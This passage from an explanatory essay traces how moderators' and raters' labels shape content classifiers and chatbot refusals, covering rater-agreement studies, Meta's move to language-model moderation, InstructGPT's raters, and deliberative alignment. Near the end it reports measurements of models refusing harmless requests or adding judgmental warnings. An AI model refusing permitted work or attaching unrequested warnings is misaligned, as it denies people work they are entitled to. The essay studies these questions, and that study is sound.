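*Batayan* (2025), a collection of tests for language models in Filipino, offers slight evidence about politics. Three native speakers labeled tweets about a Philippine election as positive, negative or neutral, and their agreement was very high (kappa 0.82). Even people who support rival candidates can agree that a tweet attacks one of them, but they might not agree on whether a platform should remove it. The three speakers weren't asked about removal, and they were too few to represent the country's voters.

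### Asking for an opinion or giving a rule

Raters in Kumar's and Sap's studies, and half of those in the 21-country study, were asked what they personally found toxic or offensive. Moderators have to say whether a post breaks the rules, and an auditor may mark them down if they answer a different question.

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, tested how instructions affect raters' labels. They randomly assigned 60 people in Britain to three groups of 20 and gave them 200 tweets that earlier raters had disagreed about. The first group said whether they personally felt each tweet was hateful. The second received detailed written guidelines and said whether each tweet met the criteria for hate speech, regardless of their own feelings. The third answered the same question as the second but received only a one-sentence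 definition.

In the group that gave opinions, two raters disagreed about a tweet 26 percent of the time on average. With the detailed guidelines, raters disagreed 6 percent of the time, and kappa rose from 0.20 to 0.78. The short definition did not reduce disagreement. Raters who got it disagreed 27.5 percent of the time, slightly more than those who had no definition, and mostly about the same tweets.

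The study is small, but the difference is so large that chance can hardly explain it. It is the best experimental support for Roberts's claim that the employer's rules override a moderator's own morals, though it also suggests that the rules have to be detailed for this to happen. People with no special training agreed 94 percent of the time about tweets the researchers had chosen for being controversial, which makes Silver's hope that any two Facebook reviewers would always make the same decision seem less unrealistic.

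The failure of the short definition is just as relevant to moderators. The Indian moderators in Chatterjee's study, who had private lists of dos and don'ts, may be closer to the raters who were given a one-sentence definition than to those given detailed guidelines. But they have advantages the raters lacked, such as training, colleagues to ask and an auditor who corrects them.

Davani and colleagues also gave half of their raters a one-sentence definition that described extremely offensive language as insulting, vulgar or hurtful. The differences between regions became somewhat smaller but remained significant, which fits the British result. Raters who are given this definition still have to decide for themselves what counts as hurtful.

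Another way to separate opinion from rule is to ask the same person about both. In *Who Should Set the Standards?*, 106 Arab raters judged whether 448 deleted Facebook posts broke Facebook's standards and whether they should be removed, with ten raters judging each post. They saw a violation in 40.6 percent of their answers but wanted the post removed in only 28.8 percent. In at least 11.8 percent of answers, therefore, a rater saw a violation but did not want the post removed.

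The standards made these raters more consistent, but not nearly as much as the guidelines in Britain did. Kappa was 0.52 when they applied the standards and 0.37 when they gave their own opinion. One reason may be that they worked from short descriptions of 24 kinds of violation, such as "supporting or praising" people engaged in terrorism, rather than a moderator's full rulebook. They also answered the questions about the rules first, which may have influenced the opinions they gave. And many posts were about the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, on which few people in the region are neutral.

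One of the deleted posts was a prayer for God's mercy on Sheikh Ahmed Yassin, the founder of Hamas. To most of the Arab raters, this was what decent people say about the dead. A moderator elsewhere could read the same words as praise for a terrorist. Both apply the same rule but understand "praise" differently. If all the raters in an office read the prayer the same way, their agreement, measured by kappa, will be excellent whichever reading they share.

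High agreement under a rule therefore doesn't prove that convictions have stopped mattering. Some of the agreement in the Arab study also came from how the researchers selected raters. As a kind of quality audit, they mixed in 50 posts with obvious answers and excluded anyone who got more than a fifth of them wrong. The remaining group then looks more united, just as it does when moderators who can't bear a rule leave.

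Even careful written guidelines leave some disagreement. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), two people used the same finished guidelines to label posts from the social network Bluesky. They agreed on every post in the group chosen as safe. Among the posts that Bluesky had moderated, they disagreed on 163, and a third person decided. In a random sample they disagreed on 31 and settled 21 of these by talking. Most of the disagreements in the study were about rudeness, intolerance and threats, where the rater has to judge how hostile a remark is. Care seems to make a difference in that judgment.

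Experienced moderators disagree too. In *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) analysed five years of records from 24 Reddit communities, whose moderators are mostly volunteers. Moderators disagreed on about one case in seven, often because they couldn't tell what a user intended, as with trolling. Almost half of the disputed cases involved a decision by automated software, so in some of them a moderator may have been correcting a program rather than a colleague. Uncertainty about users' motives seems a more likely cause of many of these disputes than religion or politics, but the records can't rule out that moderators' politics affected how they judged those motives.

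None of these studies combines a detailed rulebook with a record of the raters' religion. Kumar's team asked about religion but gave no rules. Röttger and colleagues gave some raters detailed rules but recorded only that their raters were adults in Britain, and their gender. Davani's team came closest, because they measured Purity and gave half of the raters a one-sentence definition. Their data could show whether the definition weakened the link between Purity and strict ratings, though such a short definition would probably have only a slight effect.

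A test in Manila could use pictures that a platform allows but the Catholic Church condemns, along with pictures on which the two agree. Half the raters would give their own opinion, half would apply the platform's full rulebook, and all would say how important religion was to them. Suppose that among raters giving their opinion, the devout removed 32 pictures in 100 and the others removed 20, as in the example based on Kumar's figures. If that gap of 12 shrank to one or two among raters using the rulebook, the result would support Roberts. If it fell only to eight or nine, the directors of *The Cleaners* would have been largely right about devout moderators, even if they were wrong to generalise about Filipinos.

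## How moderators' decisions become training data for classifiers

Moderators produce labels whenever they work through a queue, so platforms don't have to run experiments to get them. Meta has said it trains its technology on every reviewer decision. AlgorithmWatch's *Moderators* (2023) argues that moderation software could not exist without this data, although debates about AI often overlook the people who supply it.

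### From verdict to score

A moderator might delete a photograph of a woman in a swimsuit even though the platform's rules allow it. The platform then stores the decision with the photograph, perhaps along with the rule the moderator picked. Developers also need the date, in case they want to discard decisions that moderators made under an old rule.

Developers then have to decide which records to trust. Auditors correct some verdicts, but they review so few that most would enter the training data unchanged. Developers can get more reliable labels by asking several raters to judge the same picture and combining their answers, often by majority vote. Meta does something similar when it checks how many of its removals were right. According to Meta's *precision metric*, two people may review an item, and if they disagree, a third decides.

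A classifier gives each picture a score between 0 and 1 for the probability that it breaks the rule. At the start of training, these scores are more or less arbitrary. The training software compares each score with the moderator's label, counting a deletion as 1 and an approval as 0, and adjusts the numbers inside the model so that the next score comes a little closer to the label. After many thousands of pictures, the model can also score pictures that no moderator has seen. If moderators deleted nine in ten pictures of a certain kind, and nothing in the pictures shows which nine, a well-trained model will give each of them a score of about 0.9.

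The platform still has to choose thresholds. It might remove everything that scores above 0.85, leave up everything below 0.2 and send the rest to moderators, whose verdicts go into the training data for the classifier's next version. With a lower removal threshold, the platform would catch more nudes but also remove more swimsuit photos.

Meta already uses language models to shorten the review queue. EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* explains that the models remove posts from the queue when the company is sure they break no rule, so that moderators can concentrate on more likely violations. This saves work, but developers then get few new human labels for posts that the software considers harmless. If the software is wrong about some of them, the next version may repeat the errors. Similarly, a picture that the software takes down with confidence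 may never reach a person unless the user appeals.

### Three raters and a swimsuit

Suppose three raters vote on the swimsuit picture, and each has a 10 percent chance of removing it by mistake, independently of the others. The majority is wrong only if at least two of them err. The chance that a particular pair errs and the third rater doesn't is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.009. There are three possible pairs, which makes 0.027, and the chance that all three raters err is 0.001. The majority is therefore wrong 2.8 percent of the time. With five raters, this falls to 0.9 percent.

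If the three raters instead share a conviction that women shouldn't show themselves in swimsuits, and each removes the picture 80 percent of the time, the chance that exactly two remove it is 3 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.384, and the chance that all three do is 0.512. The majority therefore wrongly removes the picture 89.6 percent of the time. A single rater would be wrong only 80 percent of the time, and a majority of five would be wrong 94.2 percent of the time.

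Mixing the team reduces these errors. If only one of the three raters has the conviction and the other two make random mistakes at the old rate, the majority removes the swimsuit 15.4 percent of the time. If two raters have it, the figure rises to 67.2 percent. But majority voting overrules a well-informed minority as well as a prejudiced one, so a Tigrayan moderator who is alone in recognising a threat is also outvoted.

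The 80 percent is invented, but it has to be above 50 for the example to work, because voting strengthens a shared bias only on pictures that most of the raters would get wrong. In the example based on Kumar and colleagues' experiment, very religious raters flagged 32 comments in 100 and non-religious raters flagged 20. If every comment were equally likely to be flagged, majority votes by three raters from the same group would flag about 24 and 10. Both groups would flag fewer comments, though the gap between them would grow slightly. An average of 32 can also include some comments that nearly all the very religious raters flag, and voting would strengthen their bias on those, as it does in the swimsuit example.

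Training a classifier can amplify a bias that raters share, while eliminating their random mistakes. If the three raters with the shared conviction label 1,000 permitted swimsuit pictures, about 896 get the label "remove". A model that finds no difference between these and the other 104 will score them all at about 0.9, above the removal threshold of 0.85, so the platform will remove all 1,000. If the raters make only random mistakes, about 28 pictures get the wrong label, the model scores all 1,000 at about 0.03, and every picture stays up. Real swimsuits vary more than this example assumes, and a model might learn to remove only pictures of the smaller ones.

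Developers could train the model on each rater's vote instead of the majority's answer. The swimsuits would then score about 0.8, just under the threshold, and go to a moderator. This helps if the moderator works in a different office from the three raters. If she sits next to them and agrees with them, she will probably delete the picture and add another wrong label to the data.

### What an accuracy score can hide

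A quality audit can miss a moderator who keeps deleting permitted pictures, because most of what he reviews isn't borderline. If 40 of the 1,000 items in his queue are borderline nudity, such as swimsuits and paintings, and he gets only those 40 wrong, he still scores 96 percent. That is above Facebook's 95 percent target in Phoenix.

Auditors don't check all 1,000 items. A weekly sample of 50 would include two of the borderline pictures on average. In about one week in eight it would include none, and in about a third of weeks it would include three or more, which would lower the moderator's score to 94 percent or less. His manager might then warn him to be more careful. A colleague who makes 40 random mistakes in every 1,000 verdicts would get the same pattern of scores, so the manager couldn't tell from the scores which man is careless and which is wrong about a single subject. If the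 auditor shares the moderator's conviction, the score will be 100 percent.

The platform could find the problem by scoring borderline nudity separately. Ten weekly samples would contain about 20 such pictures, and a moderator who got all of them wrong would be easy to spot. Developers can test a classifier in the same way. A model that copied this moderator's verdicts exactly would also be 96 percent accurate, and it would apply his mistakes to far more pictures than he could review.

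Labels for nudity can change a good deal without any change in what users post. Meta regularly has people label a sample of posts to estimate prevalence, the share of views that go to posts that break its rules. In the last quarter of 2025, the estimated prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose by about half, from 0.06–0.07 percent to 0.09–0.11 percent. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes the apparent increase to better reviewer training and workflow changes, which affected how reviewers labelled the sample.

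Meta presents the change as an improvement, and it may well be right. If the new labels are correct, the old ones missed about a third of the nudity, and a classifier trained on labels like those would have learned to miss it too. If the new training instead made reviewers too strict, the next classifier will learn that strictness from their labels.

The company acknowledges that its labellers sometimes mistake violations for permitted posts and vice versa. It publishes its precision figures with 95% confidence intervals, which account for chance variation in which posts are sampled. A larger sample would narrow these intervals but would not correct an error that the labellers share.

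### What moderators heard about the purpose of their work

Moderators in Barcelona spent years reviewing the worst posts on social media. El Salto's *Moderadores de Facebook y TikTok* (2026), a Spanish report, says that their mental health was sacrificed to train AI and that their employer had assured them they were tracking fake news. *Facebook und Tiktok* (2026), from the Swiss site Infosperber, says that nobody told them what the work was for. Both accounts can be true if the fake news explanation was a cover story.

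The tower is evidently Torre Glòries, where CCC Barcelona Digital Services, a vendor owned by the Canadian firm Telus, moderated content for Meta. Catalan News' *Hundreds of Facebook moderators in Barcelona file complaints* (2025) reports that 344 of the vendor's workers sought compensation for severe psychological injuries. The vendor laid off 2,062 people in 2025 when its contract with Meta ended. A union argues in The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (2026) that the layoffs were retaliation for workers exercising their rights.

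Meta's description of its training data makes plausible the claim that these moderators' verdicts trained AI. The claim could be true even if nobody in Barcelona worked on a special training project. A moderator can delete a beheading video because it breaks a rule and never learn that a developer used her verdict as a label.

At TikTok's Berlin office, training the software was apparently a task in its own right. The Left Berlin's *TikTok refuses to take responsibility* (2025), a call to support a strike, says that employees had been assigned to train the AI in the preceding months. The page sides with the strikers, who had an interest in pointing out that the company wanted to replace them with AI they had trained, but who were also in a good position to know what their tasks were.

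Raina Singh was 24 when she began working in India under a contract for "data annotation", the industry's term for labelling data. At first, she read short messages and flagged scams. After six months, the vendor moved her to child abuse material without notice, and later to sorting pornography. When she complained, she was told, "Your contract says data annotation – this is data annotation," according to The Siasat Daily's retelling of a report by The Guardian.

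Another woman in the report, Monsumi Murmu, reviews at least 800 images and videos a day from the veranda of her home in Jharkhand. A program flags them first, and she classifies them as possible violations. The newspaper says such work trains AI, though it doesn't quote an employer telling either woman so. Priyam Vadaliya, who studies data work, told The Guardian that people often find out what the job is only after signing the contract and starting training.

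Singh's manager gave her a different reason to carry on, telling her, "This is God's work – you're keeping children safe." A moderator in *The Cleaners* also described her job in religious terms, but here the description came from a manager.

### Labels imposed by the client

All the errors in the swimsuit example come from the raters. Miceli, Schuessler and Yang (2020), in *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*, object that research on biased labels has paid too much attention to individual raters and too little to the clients who tell them what to look for. They argue that labels mostly reflect categories imposed on raters by people above them.

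In June and July 2019 the researchers did fieldwork at two firms that label images. One, in Buenos Aires, employed around 200 people, mostly young and from very poor neighbourhoods, at $1.70 an hour. The other, in Sofia, paid refugees from the Middle East by the picture. The researchers conducted 24 interviews in all, including some with managers at other firms and with staff at a Berlin company that buys labelled images.

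One client of the Sofia firm wanted labelled faces for software that recognises people in phone pictures. The raters had to draw a box around each face and choose a sex, an age group and one of seven ethnicities: Caucasian, Chinese, Indian, Japanese, Korean, Latino or Afroamerican. About 98 percent of the firm's workers came from the Middle East, and the list had no Middle Eastern category. Yet Ali, who managed the project, told the researchers that nobody had asked him a question about it. "Everything is clear!" he said. When raters were unsure, the firm asked the client, and its founder said that "we usually obey everything that they say".

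Any rater, devout or atheist, would have had to put an Iraqi under one of the seven headings on that list, so the raters' religion and politics don't explain what is missing from it. If the developer had replaced the whole team with people from another country, the data would have had the same gap.

In one project at the Buenos Aires firm, the client gave no categories. The team had to count the vehicles in video from a petrol station and could sort them however it liked. It began with cars, buses, trucks, motorcycles and vans, and soon had to decide whether SUVs were cars and whether an ambulance needed its own category. The freedom made people uneasy. "We try to guess what the client would value the most," said Nati, the quality analyst. Elisabeth, a reviewer, remembered an earlier project in which she had been entirely sure of her interpretation until the client rejected it and she concluded,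 "I had been wrong all along."

Roberts similarly found moderators trying to picture the taste of a site's audience, whereas the Argentine team tried to picture the client's taste. At both firms, and at the others whose managers they interviewed, Miceli and colleagues heard quality defined roughly as doing what the client expects. Raters with doubts took them to a superior more often than to each other.

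The study makes a good case that a dataset can be biased even if its raters aren't. It is less informative about convictions, because few people have religious feelings about the things being labelled, such as a dented car door or a van at a petrol station. The raters mostly agreed with the labels, so the researchers could not observe what a rater does when a client's category offends her. The firm in Buenos Aires also moderated content, but the study doesn't describe that work. Many raters in Sofia spoke limited English and may have had doubts they couldn't easily explain to a visitor.

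Ali's work on the faces also shows that a client's categories leave some judgments to the rater. The client had set old age as starting at 65, but Ali had to decide who looked older than that. When the interviewer said she would have found this hard, he zoomed in on a woman's eyes to look for wrinkles. Similarly, a platform can make "nudity" a category and exclude swimsuits from it, but a rater still has to decide whether a wet white swimsuit counts as nudity. Miceli and colleagues are probably right about where the categories come from, but raters' convictions may still affect which pictures end up in them.

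They recommend that every dataset come with a record of who chose the categories, who settled disagreements and who decided that the labels were correct. Such a record would help a developer find out why a classifier removes swimsuits. The cause could be a line in the platform's instructions, a ruling by a team leader at the vendor, like the one about choking pictures in Phoenix, or the raters' own idea of decency. Retraining the raters would help mainly in the last case.

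### Language models take over half the reviews

In May 2025, Meta wrote that large language models were beginning to outperform people "for select policy areas" (WYSU, 2025). In March 2026, it announced that it would rely less on vendors over the next few years (Meta, 2026). AI would take over work such as repetitive reviews of graphic posts. People would still make the riskiest decisions, including those about appeals of disabled accounts and reports to the police. Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) names Accenture as one of the companies that had supplied moderators.

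According to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), a summary of a Financial Times report, language models were already handling about half of Meta's review requests by June 2026, and Meta wanted to raise this to nine in ten for some kinds of content by the end of the year. Meta had been using Google's Gemini for the work and told staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark.

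Developers trained the language models partly on human reviewers' decisions in past appeals. Appeals have an advantage as training data because someone has looked at the post a second time. But this happens only when a user appeals, so if a woman doesn't contest the removal of her holiday picture, nobody reviews that decision. And if both reviewers work in the same office, they may agree for the same bad reason.

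A language model could also weaken the influence of such verdicts, because developers can give it the written rule along with the picture. A model given the rule "swimsuits are allowed" doesn't have to rely only on a moderator's past deletions. Meta could use a few hundred borderline pictures to measure how far its models follow the rule when the old verdicts contradict it.

Meta says that in its tests the models made 13 percent fewer errors than people and found 10 percent more violations. The first figure is relative. If human reviewers had an error rate of 10 percent, the models' rate would be 8.7 percent, and if the human rate was 2 percent, the models' would be 1.74 percent.

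Neither heise online nor The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* explains what counted as an error, and the error figure doesn't appear in Meta's March announcements. The closest thing to a definition is in Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025), which counts posts that software or a reviewer removed even though they followed the rules. If the tests used this definition, they would not have counted violations that stayed up as errors, which would explain why Meta reports the extra violations separately.

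Someone still has to decide which removals were wrong. Meta writes in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) that it compares a model's answers with those of its "most experienced reviewers" before letting the model make real decisions. If it calculated the 13 percent this way, an error is a disagreement with those reviewers. A model that had picked up their biases would then score better than a moderator in Manila who correctly left up a painting that the reviewers mistook for a nude.

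The total also doesn't show what kinds of errors remain. Suppose that 60 of the 100 human errors were random and 40 were wrongly deleted swimsuit photos. A model that made only 20 random errors but wrongly deleted 67 swimsuit photos would have made 87 errors, 13 percent fewer, but would be much worse for people who post beach pictures. There is no evidence that this happened at Meta. The company's results were encouraging in the area closest to nudity, adult sexual solicitation, where its models caught twice as many violating posts as its review teams did, with over 60 percent fewer mistakes. But if the 13 percent average includes these tests, the models must have improved by less than that in other areas, or even done worse than people.

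Some employees told the Financial Times that Meta was moving too fast. They said that the models still blocked harmless posts or hid them from other users, and that the company lacked adequate ways to measure the models' performance. The Decoder attributes the complaint to a single insider, who also thought there was too little oversight. Sources said the change would save billions of dollars and help pay for Meta's investments in AI. Meta rejected the criticism and denied that it was acting to save money.

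The employees have a point about measurement, though Meta does publish some figures. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts precision, the share of removals that were correct, at around 91 percent on Facebook and 92 percent on Instagram in mid-2026. About one removal in 11 on Facebook was therefore a mistake. Meta has also said that it wrongly removed less than 0.1 percent of everything people posted in a quarter. The two figures are compatible because the second is a share of all posts, most of which break no rule and stay up. Meta doesn't break down either figure by country or by the kind of picture, so users in Cairo or Manila can't find out whether the software is stricter with them than with users in Oslo.

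The same report credits language models with reducing the prevalence of nudity on Facebook from 0.10–0.11 percent at the end of 2025 to 0.07–0.08 percent in the second quarter of 2026. But Meta announced in March that its next reports would also use AI to measure prevalence. If similar models remove the nudity and then estimate how much is left, they may miss the same pictures both times. This could account for some of the measured decline, though the decline could also be entirely real.

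Replacing many offices with one model changes how errors are distributed. A vendor in Hyderabad that was too strict about bikinis affected only the posts in its own queues, while another vendor might be too lenient. A single model repeats its mistake wherever the platform uses it, and taking a vote among three runs would hardly help, because all three answers come from the same training. But if somebody looks for it, one mistake in one model is easier to find and correct than the habits of 15,000 people.

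In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, the Oversight Board asks companies for regular audits of their models' performance, human involvement in retraining, and independent oversight. As vendors lose their contracts, Meta's own specialists will increasingly retrain and test its models, and the company plans to increase their number. These specialists may share assumptions about decency, just as moderators in a Manila office might. Meta could check for this by asking raters in several countries to apply the rulebook to the same borderline pictures, without showing them the specialists' or the model's decisions.

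## How chatbots learn to refuse and whose judgment they learn from

A moderator judges a post that already exists, but a chatbot has to accept or decline a request before the text is written. Its developers therefore need labels for requests and answers as well as for posts. For example, a novelist might ask for a scene in which a couple undress on their wedding night. The developers need a way to teach the chatbot whether this is "sexual content" and whether to write it.

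### Three forms of refusal label

In supervised fine-tuning, a rater writes the answer herself. If she thinks the wedding-night scene is indecent, she writes a polite refusal. Training then makes the model slightly more likely to produce those words in reply to a similar request.

She can also compare answers the model has produced, such as a refusal and a tasteful scene, and say which is better. Developers use thousands of these choices to train a reward model, a program that gives every answer a score. The gap between two scores determines the predicted probability that a rater will prefer the higher-scoring answer. If the refusal scores one point more than the scene, that probability is 73 percent. If she prefers the scene, the software corrects the scores about 2.7 times as strongly as if she had chosen the refusal. The chatbot then answers other requests, and further training makes high-scoring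 answers more likely. One rater's distaste for wedding nights could therefore slightly affect how the chatbot answers a question about lingerie that no rater saw.

Or she can tag the request itself as harmful without looking at any answer. Developers train a safety classifier on such tags and place it in front of the chatbot. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025) describes the most common arrangement, in which the classifier blocks a request like the novelist's before it reaches the chatbot, and the user gets a fixed refusal.

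Time magazine reported in January 2023 that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had hired the Nairobi vendor Sama to label descriptions of violence, hate and sexual abuse for a filter that detects harmful text. The Kenyan raters did this under a separate labelling contract, so their labels were not moderation decisions about Facebook content.

### InstructGPT's raters

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the raters who helped train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 people through Upwork, a freelancing website, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. These raters, whom OpenAI calls labelers, wrote sample answers for about 13,000 training prompts. For about 33,000 prompts, they ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst. Ranking nine answers produces 36 pairs for the reward model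 to learn from.

In an anonymous survey of 19 raters, 22 percent gave their nationality as Filipino, 22 percent as Bangladeshi, and 17 percent as American. That means only about four were Filipino, and the published answers don't show where they lived, whether they had ever worked as moderators, or what their religion was.

In OpenAI's survey, 53 percent of the raters described their ethnicity as Southeast Asian. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a review of how companies develop language models, reports this as the share based in Southeast Asia, but ethnicity doesn't show where someone lives. OpenAI says only that most raters lived in the United States or Southeast Asia.

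Candidates had to pass a test. The researchers marked which texts in a collection were sensitive, meaning that they could arouse strong negative feelings, for example because they were sexual, violent or political, and measured how often each candidate agreed with their labels. They also compared candidates' rankings of answers with their own and graded candidates' replies to delicate requests on a seven-point scale. The cutoffs were 75 percent agreement and a grade of 6, but the researchers applied them flexibly.

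This test favours people who agree with the researchers about which texts are sensitive. A devout candidate might share their view, or she might guess which texts they would mark, much as moderators in Manila guess what would offend Americans. She could also pass if she were much stricter than the researchers only about sex, just as a moderator can pass a quality audit while misjudging every picture of a swimsuit.

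A rater can also recognise that a text is sensitive without wanting a chatbot to refuse it. A rater who disapproves of a sex scene and one who enjoys it may both mark it as sensitive, so OpenAI couldn't tell from the test which of them would prefer a refusal.

The raters who passed the test agreed with each other 72.6 percent of the time, while a separate group whom OpenAI hired without the test agreed 77.3 percent of the time. The two groups may have judged different answers, so the test didn't necessarily reduce agreement, but these figures are no evidence that it made raters agree more. To save money, OpenAI had only one person label most comparisons, so colleagues usually couldn't outvote an unusually strict rater.

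The researchers also influenced the raters after hiring them, by writing their instructions and answering their questions in a shared chat room. *Structured Like a Language Model* (2022) compares this preparation to training the model and argues that the human labour "also needs reinforcing". Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that they were aligning InstructGPT to their own preferences as well as to the raters'. For borderline cases in the final tests, they told raters to ask themselves which answer they would rather get from a helpful customer assistant. Raters could still apply their personal taste, but they were asked to judge as customers, and a devout customer may still want the assistant to do what she asked.

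The four Filipinos probably taught InstructGPT very little about refusing. During training, OpenAI told raters to put helpfulness ahead of harmlessness, and it left refusals to later research. A rater who followed these instructions would have ranked the wedding-night scene above a refusal, whatever she thought of it. Also, only about 7 percent of the training prompts in the ranking task counted as sensitive.

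OpenAI at first asked raters whether an answer was "potentially harmful". It dropped this question because raters had to speculate too much about how people would use the text. Instead, it asked narrower questions, such as whether an answer contained sexual content. That was easy to judge for a recipe, but a description of a wedding night could still require judgment.

### Training on the text of a policy

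*Decoding Alignment* found no further information about how OpenAI hired and prepared its raters for GPT-4 and later models. OpenAI has been more open about a change in method that reduces its dependence on them. Its paper *Deliberative alignment* (2024) explains how developers can teach refusals without any answers written or labelled by people.

The developers start with a model trained to be helpful, without any safety data. They give it requests along with the relevant parts of OpenAI's safety policy, and it writes out its reasoning about the policy before each answer. A reward model, which is also given the policy, filters these examples. The developers then remove the policy from the prompts and train the model on the remaining examples, so that it learns to reproduce the relevant rules itself. Finally, the reward model scores new answers against the policy, and training favours those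 that score higher.

In Constitutional AI, an earlier method, a model uses written principles to label answers, but according to OpenAI the chatbot learns only from the labels. The chatbot has to infer the limits from those labels, as a classifier does from moderators' verdicts.

OpenAI illustrates deliberative alignment with a user who asks, in a simple cipher, how to take payments for a porn site without the police tracing him. The model refuses. According to its written reasoning, running such a site might be legal, but the user wants to avoid the police. A rater who considered pornography sinful might have chosen the same refusal, and her label would not have shown why. A developer can at least read the model's reasoning, although it doesn't always reliably show what caused the answer.

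The same approach can provide training data for safety classifiers. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) starts with a written "constitution", which its developers settle before generating any examples. The constitution describes what to block and what to allow, such as journalism, historical discussion and support for victims. An exception for journalism or history could have helped Facebook's moderators in 2016, when they were deleting the napalm photograph. The training data also includes harmless requests that resemble harmful ones in topic and vocabulary but have a different purpose.

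Models can produce such examples with almost no human involvement. For *Constitutional adapters* (2026), researchers generated training texts from the 2026 constitution of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. The document has 39 sections and about 34,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The model Claude Opus 5 wrote, rewrote and scored the texts. With this method, one sentence in the constitution can influence far more examples than any single rater could label.

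A developer can also leave the policy out of the training and supply it when she uses the classifier. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a model that takes a policy and a piece of content and returns a decision with its reasoning. If the developer decides that wedding nights are acceptable after all, she can change a sentence in the policy. With a traditional classifier, which isn't given the policy, she would need new labels and another round of training.

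OpenAI has also changed what it trains its chatbots to decide. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) explains that earlier refusal training taught models to judge the user's intent and then either help or refuse. OpenAI instead trained GPT-5 to make its answer safe. During training, the model loses points for unsafe answers in proportion to their severity and earns points for helpful ones, even if they help only indirectly. The novelist might now get a scene that ends before the sex begins.

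OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows that in September 2026 the company was still measuring how often its models' answers to difficult requests stayed within its policies, and whether the models refused harmless requests or added judgmental warnings. GPT-6 Astra did better than its predecessors on both counts. OpenAI also applies stricter rules on sexual content to users it believes are under 18. The chatbot might therefore write the wedding-night scene for an adult but refuse to write it for a 15-year-old, and that refusal wouldn't show that the raters were prudish.

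### Where human labels remain

OpenAI still needed people to teach its models how to apply a policy. It first developed the method behind gpt-oss-safeguard for an internal tool, which it trained by rewarding decisions that matched those of human experts. OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can perform better than gpt-oss-safeguard and may be preferable for complicated risks.

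Labels are also hard to avoid in testing. OpenAI checks gpt-oss-safeguard against a "golden set", a collection of items whose labels it treats as correct. In one test, the model gets several policies at once and passes an item only if it gives the expected answer for all of them. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* also reports that both sizes of the model had an F1 score of 82.9 percent on a set of moderation examples that the company released in 2022. This score combines the share of flagged items that are really violations with the share of violations that the model finds.

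"Really" here means according to the labels, so a classifier could score better by sharing the labellers' biases, as in Meta's comparison of its models with experienced reviewers. Developers who tried to raise the score could teach the classifier those biases, even if they had generated all its training examples from written rules.

Borderline cases matter most here, because experts can easily agree on a request for child abuse material and still disagree about a novelist's love scene. Detailed guidelines would probably help them agree, as they did in Röttger's experiment, but people elsewhere might not accept their interpretation of "sexual".

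OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives a rough idea of how people and models now share the work of creating training data. The company used its earlier models, including GPT-5.6, to generate data, and specialised models to produce examples for safety and other purposes. It also writes that "OpenAI and our vendors create data" for a wide variety of tasks. The summary doesn't name these vendors or their countries, and its only example of the data they create is about professional office work. The generated examples may also reflect some preferences of earlier raters, since the models that produce them may have learned from human labels.

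### No documented path from Manila to a refusal

None of the documents discussed here shows that verdicts from moderators in Manila were used to train a chatbot to refuse. OpenAI's summary doesn't mention moderation verdicts. The company collected new labels for InstructGPT, and it would be wrong to assume that the four Filipino raters were former Facebook moderators.

This is only weak evidence that there is no link, because OpenAI's descriptions are so broad. In the same summary, OpenAI lists private datasets from third parties and describes them only as spanning diverse domains and contexts. A link may be more likely at Meta, which has years of moderators' verdicts and also develops chatbots. But the reports that Meta's language models learned from reviewers' decisions are about software that judges posts, and they don't mention Meta using those decisions to teach a chatbot what to refuse.

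Moderators' verdicts would also make poor refusal labels without a lot of extra work. A moderator should delete a video of a beheading, but a chatbot should be able to tell a student what happened in it. Meta's training materials told moderators to leave up "Mexican immigrants are trash!" That doesn't mean a chatbot should write this sentence for anyone who asks, because it would be producing the insult itself rather than deciding what a user may say on the platform.

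The working conditions that distort moderators' verdicts may not apply to chatbot raters either. An Indian moderator with 19 seconds for each item avoided the option that took four clicks. InstructGPT's raters could skip a task if it was very unclear, and most of those who answered OpenAI's survey enjoyed the work and thought the pay was fair. Raters at other companies may well be more rushed. Researchers can't tell from the fieldwork on moderators whether haste affects these raters' labels, so they would have to study the raters' own software and targets.

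Vague words cause much the same difficulty in both jobs. A moderator has to decide whether "sexual" or "graphic" applies to a painting, and a rater or a model has to decide whether it applies to the wedding night. If a policy doesn't settle such a case, a model's decision may depend on how its training texts used the word. Moderators' experience gives developers a good reason to write out the exceptions and check borderline requests separately, but developers have to test a particular chatbot to learn whether it is too strict.

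### Testing refusals in Southeast Asia

Tasawong and colleagues tested classifiers and chatbots in English and seven Southeast Asian languages, including Tagalog. They hired 50 raters, all students at a leading university in the region. Only three of them spoke Filipino, the Tagalog-based national language of the Philippines.

For one part of the test, the researchers listed things that people in each country are not supposed to do. They used templates to turn these into requests, such as one for a blog post encouraging the behaviour, and had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, write the answers. Four raters judged each request and answer, and the majority decided whether it was safe or harmful. If there was no clear majority, the label was "sensitive". The team had only three Filipino speakers, so either someone else cast the fourth vote on the Philippine items or fewer than four people voted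 on them.

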